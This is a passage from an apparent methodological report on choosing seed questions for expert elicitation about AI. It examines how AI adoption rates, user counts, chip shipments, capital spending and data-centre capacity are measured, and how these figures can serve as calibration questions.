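The second rate is the share of employees who work at a firm that uses AI, whether or not they use it themselves. The rates differ because most firms are small but most employees work for large ones. The next table combines Allen's figures on firm size with adoption rates from Willison's *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”* (2026), which averages the six Census surveys up to early October 2026.

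| Employees | Share of firms (%) | Share of employment (%) | Firms using AI (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–49 | 95 | 26.6 | About 23 |
| 50–99 | 2.6 | 7.6 | 27.9 |
| 100–249 | 1.5 | 9.7 | 33.5 |
| 250 or more | 0.9 | 56.2 | 40.7 |

The same answers give about 23% when the last column is weighted by share of firms and about 34% when it is weighted by share of employment.

No fixed factor converts the share of firms using AI into the employment-weighted share. In *AI Adoption in America*, McElheran, Li and colleagues (2023) found that fewer than 6% of firms in a 2018 survey used any of five AI-related technologies, but the share was just over 18% when weighted by employment, a ratio of at least three. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a working paper by Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, reports both rates for the Census survey from November 2025 to January 2026, and the ratio is less than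 two.

| Question | Each firm counted once (%) | Weighted by employment (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Did the firm use AI in a business function? | 18 | 32 |
| Do workers use AI in work-related tasks? | 23 | 41 |

Allen attributes the spread between surveys mainly to differences in samples and units of analysis. These differences matter a great deal, but the Census results suggest that weighting by employment closes only 14 of the 60 points between the Census rate of 18% and the executives' 78%, so something else must explain most of the gap. Allen suggests that Census respondents may still think of AI use as something substantial, because the survey used to ask a narrower question. Executives may know more about their firms than the person who fills in a government form, or may feel pressure to say that they use AI. The technology counted also matters, since the executives' rate falls from 78% to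 54% when only large language models are included.

*Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of nearly 6,000 executives in the United States, the United Kingdom, Germany and Australia. Of their firms, 69% used AI, but the executives themselves used it for an average of only an hour and a half a week.

If 41% of workers use generative AI at work, as the worker survey found, then at least 41% must work somewhere that AI is in use. The Census survey's employment-weighted rate for AI use in workers' tasks is also 41%. Both figures could be right only if everyone at those firms used AI and nobody at any other firm did. The two surveys don't cover quite the same employers, as the Census Bureau leaves out public administration, but it is still implausible that both are right. Either the Census rate is too low or the worker rate is too high. A low Census rate seems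 likely to be at least part of the explanation, since 10–11% of Census respondents in late 2025 said they did not know whether their business used AI.

### How often, and who pays

The share of workers counted as AI users depends on how often they must use AI to qualify. In the Real-Time Population Survey, 41% of workers used generative AI for work, 35% had used it at least once in the previous week, and 12% had used it daily. Allen also cites a mid-2025 Gallup survey in which 8% of workers used AI daily. The Gallup figure is a few months older, which explains part of the gap. A third survey found that 33% of workers who use generative AI do so every day. If 41% of all workers are users, that would be about 14% of all workers.

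Ramp's index uses payments, so it doesn't depend on respondents' memories. But it misses free tools and AI features built into other software, as the St. Louis Fed's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026) points out. It also counts subscriptions that nobody uses. The payments can also be small. TechInformed reports that the median adopter in Ramp's summer 2026 data spent $12 per employee a month, while the top 1% of adopters had a median of $7,401.

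The larger problem is that Ramp's customers are not a random sample of American businesses. The St. Louis Fed's article nevertheless says that more than half of "all businesses" paid for AI in September 2026, although its data series refers to "Ramp Businesses". Payment-based estimates depend heavily on which businesses are counted. In JPMorganChase's *Understanding AI use by small businesses*, which also uses payment data, only 6.5% of small firms that started in 2025 paid for an AI tool in their first month.

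In Ramp's data for December 2025, 36.8% of businesses paid OpenAI, 16.7% paid Anthropic and 4.3% paid Google. These rates add up to 57.8%, more than the overall rate of 46.6%, because some businesses paid more than one company. An organiser who asks for "OpenAI's share" has to say whether it is a share of businesses or of spending.

The index also has more than one version. Ramp's *Business Spending Report Spring 2026* (2026) put adoption at 50.4% for March 2026. That June, Ramp announced changes to its method in *How much does it cost to be AI-pilled?* (2026). *AI adoption in 2026* (Benaich, 2026) gives 55.9% for September. The 5.5-point difference may be partly due to the change in method, so a seed question about growth should take both figures from one saved copy of the revised series.

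### How a new question nearly doubled the official rate

From September 2023, the Census Bureau asked whether a business had used AI in the last two weeks "in producing goods or services". When it resumed collecting data on 17 November 2025, after a government shutdown, it asked whether a business had used AI "in any of its business functions". Goldschlag, of the Economic Innovation Group, a research organisation, puts the rate of AI use at 10% in September 2025 under the old wording and 17.3% in November under the new one.

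Little of that 7.3-point jump can be real growth. Allen found that the rate rose 3.9 points in the year to September, or about two thirds of a point every two months. At that pace, more than 6.5 of the 7.3 points came from the wording. The two effects cannot be measured exactly, because the shutdown left the survey without data for six weeks and the bureau did not ask both questions side by side in the core survey.

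The old question had confused people. Ramp quotes a Census document in which some respondents said it did not apply to them because they did not think of their business as producing goods or services. Others first answered no, then mentioned using AI for hiring, accounting or project management. According to Ramp, a Census economist who worked on the survey opposed the change because it would end the series that had tracked adoption since 2023.

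Multiplying the old rates by 1.73, the ratio of 17.3 to 10, does not correct for the break in individual industries, because the change affected them differently. Allen reports that the change raised the rate by 47% in professional services, to about 33%, and by 159% in manufacturing, to about 12%. Multiplying manufacturing's old rate of 4.7% by 1.73 would give only 8%. A seed question about growth should therefore use two dates on the same side of the break.

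The broader question may still miss many users. The European Union's survey lists eight AI technologies and asks whether a firm uses any of them. In that survey, the rate of AI use for any purpose is on average five times the rate for production. The St. Louis Fed's *Measuring AI Adoption among Firms* (2026) applied this relationship to the American production rate for early 2025 and predicted that 34% of US firms used AI for some purpose. When firms were asked the broader question, half that share reported using AI. One possible reason is that a list of technologies reminds people of tools they would otherwise forget.

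A second change came on 19 October 2026, when the Census Bureau began asking about "Super Intelligence or SI", with a note that this was formerly called AI, and replaced the examples in the question. An executive order had told federal agencies to call AI "Super Intelligence". Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks* lists a national rate of 24.6% in the last survey before the change and 24.2% and 25.0% in the next two. With about 20,000 responses per survey, a difference of up to 0.7 points between two surveys is within sampling error, so these figures show no clear break.

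The new name may have made more respondents unsure. IBTimes UK's *More US Businesses Say They 'Do Not Know' Whether They Use AI* (2026) reports that "Do not know" answers reached 13.9%, but that nobody has established a link to the new wording. Businesses that give this answer stay in the denominator, so a larger share of them can lower the measured usage rate. If their share rose from 10% to 14%, drawing from users and non-users in proportion, a rate of 25% would fall by about a point even if no business changed its use of AI.

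Dates cause smaller errors. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) reports an AI use rate of 19.8% for the collection period ending 3 May 2026. Kent Applied dates each survey by the two weeks the question covers, which come before the collection period, so it lists 19.8% under 19 April and 19.5% under 3 May. A summary by Bonney and colleagues puts adoption at about 18% "as of April 2026", which is when the bureau published the results. The businesses had answered between November and February. The seed record should state whether its date refers to the period the question covers, the collection period or publication.

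### Sampling error is the small part

The Census Bureau publishes a standard error with each estimate. To calculate it, the Bureau divides the responses into ten groups, leaves out one group at a time and measures how much the estimate changes (*Business Trends and Outlook Survey Methodology*, 2026). In a simple random sample of 20,000 responses, a rate of 18% would have a 90% confidence interval of about plus or minus half a point. The real interval is somewhat wider because the responses have unequal weights. Goldschlag puts the standard errors for single industries at 1 to 3 points. The national sampling error is still much smaller than the seven-point difference from a new question or the 14-point difference from weighting by employment.

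Published intervals also leave out the effect of businesses that don't reply. Bonney and colleagues report that about 117,000 businesses answered the special set of AI questions, a response rate of around 10%. The sampling margin is only about 0.2 percentage points. But suppose 18% of the businesses that answered used AI, compared with 23% of those that did not. The rate for all businesses would then be 0.1 × 18 + 0.9 × 23 = 22.5%, which is 4.5 points higher than the rate among those that answered. The Census Bureau adjusts for state, industry and size, but this cannot correct for differences between businesses that are alike in those respects, such as when one ignores surveys because it is busy adopting new software. The bureau says it has no direct measurement of such errors.

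The published interval is therefore the right measure of the answer's uncertainty only for a question about what this survey would find if it asked every business in the same way. A question about how many American firms "really" use AI has no comparable interval. The organisers would first have to choose a definition, and that choice could more than double the answer.

### Weekly users, monthly users and subscribers

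AI companies count their own users and can choose which unit to report. OpenAI has usually reported weekly users of ChatGPT, while Google has reported monthly users of its rival, Gemini. A monthly count is always at least as large as a weekly count of the same service. If 40 million people use a chatbot every day and another 60 million use it on one day a month, it has 100 million monthly users but only about 54 million users in an average week. A rival reporting 60 million weekly users would appear smaller, although more people use it in an average week.

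A company's count of active users also doesn't show whether a user is a person or an account, or whether opening the app is enough to be counted. Someone with separate accounts for work and home may count twice, and a family that shares one account may count once. Without these details, nobody can convert the count into a share of the world's adults.

Counts of paying customers have a similar gap. According to a report carried by the news aggregator 1001rss, OpenAI said in November 2025 that it had a million business customers, but its number of paid users was unclear. A business customer can be a shop with one subscription or a bank with 50,000. Ramp's data can't supply the number of paid users, because it shows how many of Ramp's customers pay OpenAI, not how many of their employees have an account.

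User counts work only in questions that ask what the source reported, such as "How many weekly users did the company report on this date?" They are also among the easiest AI facts to remember, since companies announce them as round numbers in speeches and earnings calls. If the target questions are about chatbot use, the organisers can ask how much the count grew between two announcements that used the same unit, because fewer people will remember that figure.

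### Acknowledgements of AI in mathematics papers

A different approach is to count the traces that AI use leaves behind. Among mathematics preprints on arXiv, the archive where researchers post papers before publication, the share that acknowledge AI rose from 4% in April 2026 to 25% in August. If only authors who used AI acknowledge it, then:

share acknowledging AI = share using AI × share of users who acknowledge it

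The share of mathematicians who acknowledged using AI in their papers grew about sixfold in four months. Either a rise in use or a rise in disclosure among users could have driven this growth. If half of users acknowledged AI throughout, use rose from 8% to 50%. If instead half of mathematicians used AI throughout, the share of users who acknowledged it rose from 8% to 50%.

The share of authors who already used AI in April limits how much of the increase can come from new use. If half already used it, use could at most have doubled, so the rate at which users acknowledged it must have at least tripled to explain the rise. New use could explain the whole increase only if no more than 16% of authors used AI in April. A confidential survey of authors in both months would have separated the two effects. Without one, the count shows only that at least about a quarter of August's papers involved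 AI in some way.

The share also depends on what counts as an acknowledgement. An author may thank a model for finding the central proof or for correcting the English, and a keyword search would also pick up statements that no AI was used. The total number of papers can change too, because authors who work faster with AI may post more. An organiser could use the August share as a seed question if the record contains the exact counting rule, but should not present the answer as the share of mathematicians who use AI.

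### Two adoption seeds

Both questions below start from the same published rate, so the experts don't have to guess the definition. The first tests whether they understand how adoption varies with firm size, and the second tests their sense of how fast adoption is growing.

| Field | Weighting seed | Growth seed |
|---|---|---|
| Question | Between November 2025 and January 2026, 18% of US firms with employees said they had used AI in at least one business function in the previous two weeks. What is the rate if each firm counts in proportion to its number of employees? | The same survey found a rate of 18% between November 2025 and January 2026, counting each firm once. What rate did it find for the two weeks ending 4 October 2026? |
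| Recorded answer | 32 | 24.6 |
| Quantity and unit | Employment-weighted share of firms, in per cent | Firm-weighted share of firms, in per cent |
| Exact model or population | US employer businesses outside farming, as the Census Bureau defines them; "do not know" answers stay in the denominator | The same |
| Who measured it | Census Bureau, in its special set of AI questions | Census Bureau, in its regular two-weekly survey |
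| Source page | Abstract of *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* | The bureau's national results file, checked against Kent Applied's table |
| Vintage | Page as revised on 7 May 2026 | Release of 22 October 2026 |
| Tie-break rule | Use the rate for business functions, not the 41% for workers' tasks | Use the period the question covers, not the collection period; ignore results after the October 2026 rewording |
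| Answer uncertainty | 31.5–32.5, from rounding | None for the survey's result; about 24.1–25.1 for all such firms under the same question |

An expert who knows only that large firms adopt AI more often can work towards the first answer. More than half of employees work at firms with at least 250 people, so the answer must be much closer than 18% to the rate for large firms. The second answer is public but easy to forget, because the Census Bureau publishes a new figure every two weeks.

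The organisers should not add a third seed about the rate just after the question changed in November 2025. Its answer is 17.3%, which experts could guess from the 18% in the other two questions.

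## Chip shipments, capital spending and data-centre capacity

The amount of AI computing power in existence depends on the stage at which chips are counted. A manufacturer sells the chip, a buyer installs it in a data centre, the data centre begins operating, and a company that may not own the chip runs AI models on it. Few of these companies publish quantities, so most of the available counts are estimates by Epoch AI. Spending is better documented because listed companies have to file accounts, but the accounts rarely separate AI spending from other spending.

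### From chips sold to chips in use

Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that by the end of 2025, manufacturers had sold AI chips with the combined computing power of about 20 million Nvidia H100s, and that chips equivalent to about 16 million H100s were operating. Epoch AI derived the second figure from sales by assuming that a chip starts operating one quarter after it is sold, so the figure includes only chips sold by the end of September. With a lag of two quarters, it would be about 12 million.

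Each extra month of lag therefore removes about 1.3 million H100-equivalents from the operating stock. The evidence on the lag is mixed. CoreWeave, which rents out AI chips, said in May 2025 that installation took about three months, but by late 2025 it needed only weeks. Nvidia may record a sale before installation begins, when it delivers chips to a server manufacturer. *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) assumes a lag of four months for Huawei's chips. The operating stock would be 18.7 million with a one-month lag and 14.7 million with a four-month lag. An organiser who asks for the operating stock should record a range of at least 12–19 million, and a wider one to allow for errors in the sales estimate.

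The figure of 20 million can refer to computing capacity as well as chip sales. Epoch AI's *Largest AI Data Center* puts the world's computing capacity at 20.2 million H100-equivalents on 31 March 2026, which is consistent with sales of 20 million by December and a one-quarter lag. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer*, published in January 2026, gives an earlier figure of more than 15 million. As with survey results, the seed record should state which date the figure describes.

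Epoch AI tracks the last link, chip use, separately from ownership. *Data on AI Chip Owners* covers ownership, and *AI Chip Users Documentation* describes estimates of what AI developers use. OpenAI rents most of its chips. It disclosed 1.9 gigawatts of data-centre capacity at the end of 2025, which Epoch AI converts to about 1.7 million H100-equivalents. That is 11% of the world's operating stock assuming a one-quarter lag, or 14% assuming a two-quarter lag. Including the chips that Microsoft uses to sell access to OpenAI's models might raise OpenAI's total by about 25%. Google owned about 5 million H100-equivalents, but its AI laboratory, Google DeepMind, probably used less than half of them.

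### How researchers estimate chip sales

Epoch AI estimates Nvidia's chip shipments by dividing revenue by an average price. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said in late 2025 that the company had sold 4 million Hopper-generation chips, which include the H100, outside China for $100 billion. That is $25,000 per chip. However, Epoch AI estimates from Nvidia's accounts that Hopper revenue was about $126 billion, which would mean 5 million chips at $25,000 each or 4.2 million at $30,000.

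Huang also said that Nvidia had shipped 6 million chips of the next generation, Blackwell. He was counting dies, the separate pieces of silicon, and each Blackwell chip contains two, so his figure amounts to 3 million chips. Epoch AI's revenue model gives about 2.5 million. Any of these three figures could be the answer to a question about how many "Blackwells" Nvidia had shipped.

Google's AI chips, called TPUs, require more steps because Google does not sell them in the way Nvidia does. Google designs them with Broadcom, an American chip company, and buys the finished chips from it. Broadcom earned about $20 billion from AI semiconductors in 2025, of which about 65% came from custom chips and the rest from networking. Google probably accounted for about 90% of the custom chips, so it spent roughly $12 billion. Epoch AI then estimates the price of a chip from its production cost and Broadcom's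 profit margin:

price = production cost / (1 − margin)

The margin could be from 50% to 65%. A chip that costs $1,000 to make would sell for $2,000 at a 50% margin and about $2,860 at 65%, so the same $12 billion would buy 30% fewer chips at the higher margin.

Most of the 90% intervals in Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* extend by a factor of about 1.5 in each direction, which can be too narrow. Epoch AI first estimated that Amazon had 2.5 million of its Trainium2 chips, partly from satellite images of two data centres. A factor of 1.5 would have given a range of 1.7 to 3.75 million. In February 2026, Amazon disclosed that it had just over 1.4 million, below that range, and the following month Epoch AI cut its estimate to match. Amazon's figure is still slightly ambiguous because the company said the chips had "landed", which could mean that they had arrived or that they were running.

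### What an H100-equivalent measures

To add up different chips, Epoch AI compares each type with the H100, the most widely used AI chip in 2023 and 2024:

H100-equivalents = Σ nᵢ × (Pᵢ / P of the H100)

Here nᵢ is the number of chips of type i, and Pᵢ is the peak number of 8-bit operations each can perform per second. Nvidia's B200 and B300 each count as about 2.5 H100s, Google's TPUv7 as 2.3 and Huawei's Ascend 910C as 0.76.

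Converting chip counts to H100-equivalents can change a growth rate considerably. Josh You estimates in *Broadcom TPU shipments doubled to 2M H100-equivalents* that Broadcom shipped roughly 800,000 TPUs in the third quarter of 2026, about 65% more than in the second, while their combined computing power doubled to 2 million H100-equivalents. This implies second-quarter shipments of about 485,000 chips, or 1 million H100-equivalents, and an increase of about 21% in the average chip's computing power (2 / 1.65 = 1.21). The third-quarter average was 2.5 H100-equivalents per chip, slightly above the TPUv7. Rounding could explain this, but newer chips may also have raised the average, since CRN's *Broadcom Q3 Results* reports that Broadcom began production shipments of the TPU 8i during its third quarter. An organiser who asks how fast TPU shipments grew therefore has to specify whether to measure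 them in chips or computing power.

Revisions also affect the two units differently. In January 2026, Epoch AI concluded that Google had switched to newer TPUs faster than Epoch had assumed. The revision raised Epoch's estimate of the computing power of all TPUs by 36%, but its estimate of the number of chips by only 5%.

The choice of number format seldom affects a chip's value in H100-equivalents, because most chips perform twice as many 8-bit operations as 16-bit ones. The Siyuan 590, from the Chinese company Cambricon, is an exception if its published specifications are right. It performs 512 trillion 8-bit operations per second, or 0.26 of an H100, and 345 trillion 16-bit operations per second, or 0.35 of an H100. The roughly 110,000 that Cambricon sold in 2025 therefore equal about 29,000 H100s in 8-bit performance and 38,000 in 16-bit performance.

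An H100-equivalent also leaves out memory and the connections between chips. Both matter for inference (running finished models) because a chip cannot process data faster than it arrives. Li (2026) introduces an index that accounts for both in *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance*. Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* applies the index to chip sales and reports that the world's capacity for running AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while 8-bit computing power grew only 2.6-fold. H100-equivalents still suit a seed question, provided the question defines them as peak 8-bit operations and does not ask what the chips can accomplish.

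### Capital expenditure

Capital expenditure is what a company spends on long-lived assets such as buildings, servers and chips. It is the best documented quantity in this section because listed companies publish it in audited annual accounts. If a question specifies the company, year and accounting line, the answer can be recorded as a single figure, but the question writer can get any of these details wrong.

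A company's financial year may not match the calendar year. Nvidia's fiscal year 2025 ended on 26 January 2025, so almost all of it fell in 2024. Its data-centre revenue was $115.3 billion for that year and $131.4 billion for the next three quarters, up to October 2025. An expert who took "2025" to mean the calendar year would give a much higher answer, which would be correct for that period. The choice of revenue line also matters, because data-centre revenue includes networking equipment. Without it, the fiscal 2025 figure is $102.3 billion.

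Finance leases cause a similar problem for capital expenditure. A company that takes a data centre on a finance lease records the building as an asset but does not pay the full price at the start. The lease therefore does not appear in the cash-flow statement as a purchase of property and equipment, though some companies include it in the capital expenditure they announce. If a company pays $60 billion in cash for equipment and signs finance leases worth $20 billion, its capital expenditure is $60 billion without the leases and $80 billion with them. The question should name the accounting line, such as "purchases of property and equipment".

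Capital expenditure also covers more than AI. According to Epoch AI, Google's rose from $52 billion in 2024 to $91–93 billion in 2025. Most of this was for AI, but Google does not consistently publish the AI share.

| Definition of Google's capital spending in 2025 | Amount ($ billion) | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| All long-lived assets | 91–93 | Company figure |
| AI assets of every kind | More than about 46 | "Most" of the total |
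| TPUs bought through Broadcom | 12–13 | Estimate from Broadcom's revenue |

Only the first row could supply a firm answer, and even there the organisers should replace the range with the single figure in the annual report. A full-year range is usually guidance, a company's forecast of its own results, and can be badly wrong. Intel missed its 2024 sales target of $500 million for its Gaudi AI chips, then set a 2025 target of 200,000 to 250,000 chips, which Epoch AI doubts it reached.

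Capital expenditure is the wrong measure for companies that rent their computing power. OpenAI reportedly spent $16 billion on cloud computing in 2025. This is an operating cost for OpenAI, while the chips appear in the capital expenditure of the companies that own them. Outside investors may also pay for the hardware. CRN reports that Broadcom and two investment firms, Apollo and Blackstone, arranged $35 billion to fund a one-gigawatt deployment for Anthropic.

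### Announced, built and powered capacity

Companies usually describe data centres by their electrical capacity in megawatts (MW). Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) uses IT power, the capacity needed for the computing hardware, excluding cooling. An IT power figure still depends on whether it includes planned buildings and empty racks.

Huawei's data centre in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, shows how much built capacity and operating capacity can differ. Cottier and Bye estimated its capacity from the cooling equipment visible in satellite images. They judged a building to be operating if they saw, for example, water vapour rising from its cooling towers or fans turning. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) gives the history of each building.

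| Stage | What it covers | IT power (MW) |
|---|---|---|
| Announced | Up to 50 buildings, in an unconfirmed second phase | No figure |
| Projected for early 2028 | Five AI buildings, one of them under construction | 351 |
| Built | Four buildings, if every rack were full | 286 |
| Built and equipped | The same four, with about 76% of racks in use | 216 |
| Operating in November 2026 | Three of the four | 170 |

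SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee is the world's largest AI data centre by computing power. Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* (2026) describes the site as of August. How Horinger compares in size depends on the unit of measurement.

| Measure | Horinger | Colossus 2 | Horinger as a share of Colossus 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operating IT power | 170 MW | 946 MW | 18% |
| Capital cost | $6.4 billion | $35.8 billion | 18% |
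| Computing power | 81,000 H100-equivalents | 1,112,000 H100-equivalents | 7% |

The share is smaller for computing power because Nvidia's chips provide more of it per watt. Colossus 2 has about 1,180 H100-equivalents per megawatt and Horinger about 480. The 7% is also very uncertain, because Cottier and Bye inferred Horinger's chips from Huawei's sales at the time each building opened. Their 90% interval runs from 36,000 to 141,000 H100-equivalents, or 3% to 13% of Colossus 2, without allowing for error in the Colossus 2 figure.

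Which AI data centre is largest also depends on the definition. Amazon's New Carlisle site in Indiana has the most operating IT power, at 1,037 MW. Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin has the most planned IT power, at 2,263 MW, and Colossus 2 has the most computing power. The ranking by operating IT power is close to a tie. Epoch AI says that its estimates of IT power are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value about 80% of the time. If the errors are log-normal, the factor for a 90% range is 1.4^(1.645/1.282), or about 1.54, which gives Colossus 2 a range of about 610 to 1,460 MW of IT power.

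### Chip power, site power and electricity used

A site's total power is higher than its IT power because of cooling and other losses. To estimate total power, Epoch AI multiplies IT power by about 1.2 for the biggest cloud companies, such as Google and Amazon, and 1.4 for most others. Power figures for Colossus 2's first group of 110,000 Nvidia processors, which began operating in October 2025, can therefore differ depending on whether they include these losses.

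| Measure | Power (MW) |
|---|---|
| "Compute power" in SpaceX's filing | 210 |
| IT power | 239 |
| Whole-site capacity, at a ratio of 1.4 | 335 |
| Average use, at 60–80% of whole-site capacity | 200–270 |

The filing does not define "compute power". Epoch AI worked out that it probably means the power of the servers that contain the chips, which is more than the chips alone would need. It also says a data centre draws roughly twice the combined maximum power of its chips.

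The average in the last row comes from Epoch AI's overview of 99 AI data centres, which typically use 60–80% of their capacity because of idle time and maintenance. Together, the sites have 15.7 gigawatts of IT power and 20.4 gigawatts of whole-site capacity. If they ran for a year at 60–80% of their whole-site capacity, they would use about 107 to 143 terawatt-hours (20.4 gigawatts × 8,760 hours × 0.6 or 0.8).

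The International Energy Agency's much larger total, about 485 terawatt-hours in 2025, covers all data centres, including those that store files, stream video and process payments. That is an average draw of about 55 gigawatts. Dividing Epoch AI's total by the agency's would not give AI's share, because Epoch AI's list describes late 2026 and leaves out most of the world's AI chips. In March 2026, its tracked sites contained only 26% of estimated world capacity. An organiser can use the agency's figure in a question about data centres, but not in one about AI's electricity use.

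National totals can be even less reliable. *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom* (Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi, 2026) notes that published estimates of China's data-centre capacity differ by a factor of 15. Its own count, based on more than 1,000 facilities, is over 24 gigawatts for data centres of all kinds. Many Chinese operators are not listed on a stock exchange and publish no accounts, so an organiser has little to check such a total against.

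### Which figures to use

The most reliable seed questions come from company accounts, followed by counts that companies have disclosed. The ranges below are for questions about the true quantity, not about what a source reported.

| Rank | Quantity | Basis | Suggested 90% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Capital expenditure, revenue or units sold, as filed | Company accounts | None, if the question names the year and the accounting line |
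| 2 | Chip counts announced by the seller or owner | Rounded public statements | About 10%, once the unit is clear |
| 3 | IT power of one operating site | Satellite images, permits and chip counts | Within a factor of 1.5 |
| 4 | Chips sold, where the seller gives no count | Revenue divided by estimated prices | Within a factor of 1.5, or 2 for Amazon's older chips |
| 5 | Computing power operating worldwide | Estimated sales and an assumed lag | At least 12–19 million H100-equivalents for the end of 2025 |
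| 6 | Computing power of a site with undisclosed chips | Estimated power and an assumed mix of chips | Within a factor of 2 or more |
| Unsuitable | Announced capacity, AI's share of electricity | Plans, or totals that include other uses | None |

Few chipmakers report unit counts in their filings, but Cambricon does. Its 2025 annual report lists 127,673 chips made and 117,436 sold, so a seed question based on it still has to specify production or sales. Both totals include small chips for devices, and Epoch AI estimates that about 110,000 of the chips sold were Siyuan 590s.

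The first seed below is a reported figure from the seller's side of the AI build-out, where Broadcom, unlike most buyers, separates AI from its other business. The second is an estimate, so its question is about what the source found.

| Field | Spending seed | Capacity seed |
|---|---|---|
| Question | Broadcom reported AI semiconductor revenue of about $5.2 billion for its fiscal quarter ending in early August 2025. What did it report for the same quarter of 2026? | In November 2026, a research group estimated that the computing hardware at SpaceX's Colossus 2 could draw 946 MW and the hardware at Huawei's Horinger site 170 MW. By its estimates, how many times as much computing power did Colossus 2 have, in peak 8-bit operations per second? |
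| Recorded answer | 16.7 | 13.7 |
| Quantity and unit | Billions of US dollars in one quarter | Ratio of H100-equivalents |
| Exact model or population | Broadcom's AI chips and AI networking products, for all customers | Chips operating at each site, without planned or unopened buildings |
| Who measured it | Broadcom | Epoch AI |
| Source page | Broadcom's results for the quarter, checked against Fierce Network's *Broadcom predicts AI chip revenue to double in 2027* | Epoch AI's pages on the two sites |
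| Vintage | Results as first published | Horinger page of 6 November 2026 and Colossus 2 page of 12 August 2026, from saved copies |
| Tie-break rule | Use AI semiconductor revenue, not the total revenue of $29.6 billion | Divide 1,112,000 by 81,000; do not use projected capacity |
| Answer uncertainty | None for this wording | None for this wording; about 8–31 for the true ratio, from Horinger's interval alone |

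In the second question, an expert who used only the power figures would estimate a ratio of 5.6. To get closer to the answer, the expert also has to judge how much more efficient Nvidia's chips are than Huawei's.

The organisers can turn the first question into a prediction if the panel meets before Broadcom publishes its next results. Broadcom expects AI semiconductor revenue of $21.7 billion for its fourth quarter, according to Fierce Network. The organisers can include that forecast in the question so that every expert starts from it and judges how far the outcome will differ.

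## Choosing seeds for the expertise a panel needs

A good answer to a seed question takes knowledge of the subject and skill at stating uncertainty. Knowledge brings an expert's median close to the recorded answer and justifies a narrow range. Skill lets the expert match the width of the range to how much they don't know. An engineer who builds data centres but gives ranges that are far too narrow can be less well calibrated than someone who knows nothing about them and gives very wide ranges.

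### Knowledge, skill and recall

The subject of a question and the form of the answer determine which ability it tests.

| Kind of question | Example | What it tests |
|---|---|---|
| Unrelated subject, with percentiles | Tomorrow's highest temperature in the host city | Skill at stating uncertainty |
| Panel's subject, best estimate only | How many times as much computing power Colossus 2 has as Horinger | Knowledge |
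| Panel's subject, with percentiles | The same ratio, with 5th, 50th and 95th percentiles | Both |
| Famous figure | The month in which OpenAI launched GPT-4 | Mostly recall |

According to Hanea and Nane, some practitioners take practice questions from an unrelated subject, such as the weather, so that experts can concentrate on how they express uncertainty. These questions are useful for training, but using them as seeds could give a large weight to someone who knows nothing about AI.

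In the Classical Model, the calibration score mainly reflects skill and, among well-calibrated experts, the information score mainly reflects knowledge. If two experts have the same calibration score but one knows more and has twice the other's information score, that expert gets two thirds of their combined weight.

Remembering a seed's answer instead of estimating it distorts both of an expert's scores. In a comment on Steinhardt's *AI forecasting two years in* (2023), a review of forecasts about AI benchmarks, one forecaster reported skipping a question because they had learned GPT-4's result many months before the public. Organisers can't rely on everyone to volunteer this, so they should ask after each seed whether the expert had already seen the figure. If anyone had, the simplest remedy is to drop that seed for the whole panel, since calibration scores are comparable only when they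 come from the same number of seeds. Organisers therefore need a few spare questions.

### Six categories and the people who know them

The table matches each category of AI fact to the specialists who should do well on it. It also gives example target questions for which the category supplies domain seeds, and others for which it supplies only adjacent seeds.

| Category | Knowledge it draws on | Specialists likely to do well | Domain seeds for targets about | Adjacent seeds for targets about |
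|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark scores | Evaluation practice | Researchers who test models and agents | Future scores and time horizons | Harm from AI-assisted attacks, automation of jobs |
| Training compute | Model training | Engineers who have trained large models | Size of future training runs, models above a legal threshold | Future capabilities |
| Release and milestone dates | Product news | Analysts and journalists who follow AI companies | Delays between announcement and public access | Arrival of human-level AI |
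| Inference prices | Cloud markets | People who buy or sell access to models | Future cost of a fixed capability | Speed of adoption, number of AI-assisted attacks |
| Adoption and usage | Survey statistics | Labour economists and survey statisticians | Future share of firms or workers using AI | Job losses, productivity |
| Chips, spending and data centres | Supply chains and finance | Semiconductor and equity analysts | Future computing capacity, effects of export controls | Size of future training runs, national AI capabilities |

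A question's wording can change which row it belongs in. A question about the cost of a benchmark run draws on knowledge of cloud markets, but if it states the token price, as the GPT-5.2 seed does, it belongs under evaluation practice. A question about a compute figure belongs partly in the first row if Epoch AI inferred the figure from benchmark scores.

A panel on a broad subject may need seeds from several rows, and few people know all the subjects those rows cover. An economist who understands the Census survey may have no idea how many tokens a model reads in training. Hanea and Nane say that researchers do not yet know how well experts extrapolate to neighbouring subjects. They suggest separate panels, each with its own seeds, if resources allow.

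### How specialists and generalists did on benchmarks

The table's assignments are judgements, and only the first row has been tested much. If benchmark seeds draw on specialist knowledge, AI researchers should answer them better than good forecasters who aren't specialists.

In August 2021, Jacob Steinhardt's research group at Berkeley began collecting suitable forecasts through a contest on Hypermind, a platform that pays forecasters for accurate probabilities. The prize pool was $5,000 for each benchmark question. Forecasters gave probability distributions for the best score on four benchmarks at the end of June in each of the next four years. *AI forecasting one year in* (Steinhardt, 2022) reports the first results. On MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems, the forecast was 12.7% and the best score was 50.3%. On MMLU, a general-knowledge test, the forecast was 57.1% and the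 best score was about 68%. Both results were in the far tails of the forecasters' distributions. Progress was also somewhat faster than expected in video recognition, but slower than expected in resisting images altered to fool a model.

Hypermind's interface prevented very wide distributions on some questions, which explains part of the failure. But Steinhardt had also paid Samotsvety, a group of forecasters with a good record, to forecast the 2026 MATH score without that restriction. The 2022 score was already at about the 75th percentile of that forecast.

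The result also shows how much a question's answer can depend on its date. A model called Minerva raised the best MATH score from about 7% to 50.3% on the day the question resolved. If the deadline had been a day earlier, the recorded answer would have been about 7%, and the same forecasters would have looked slightly too optimistic.

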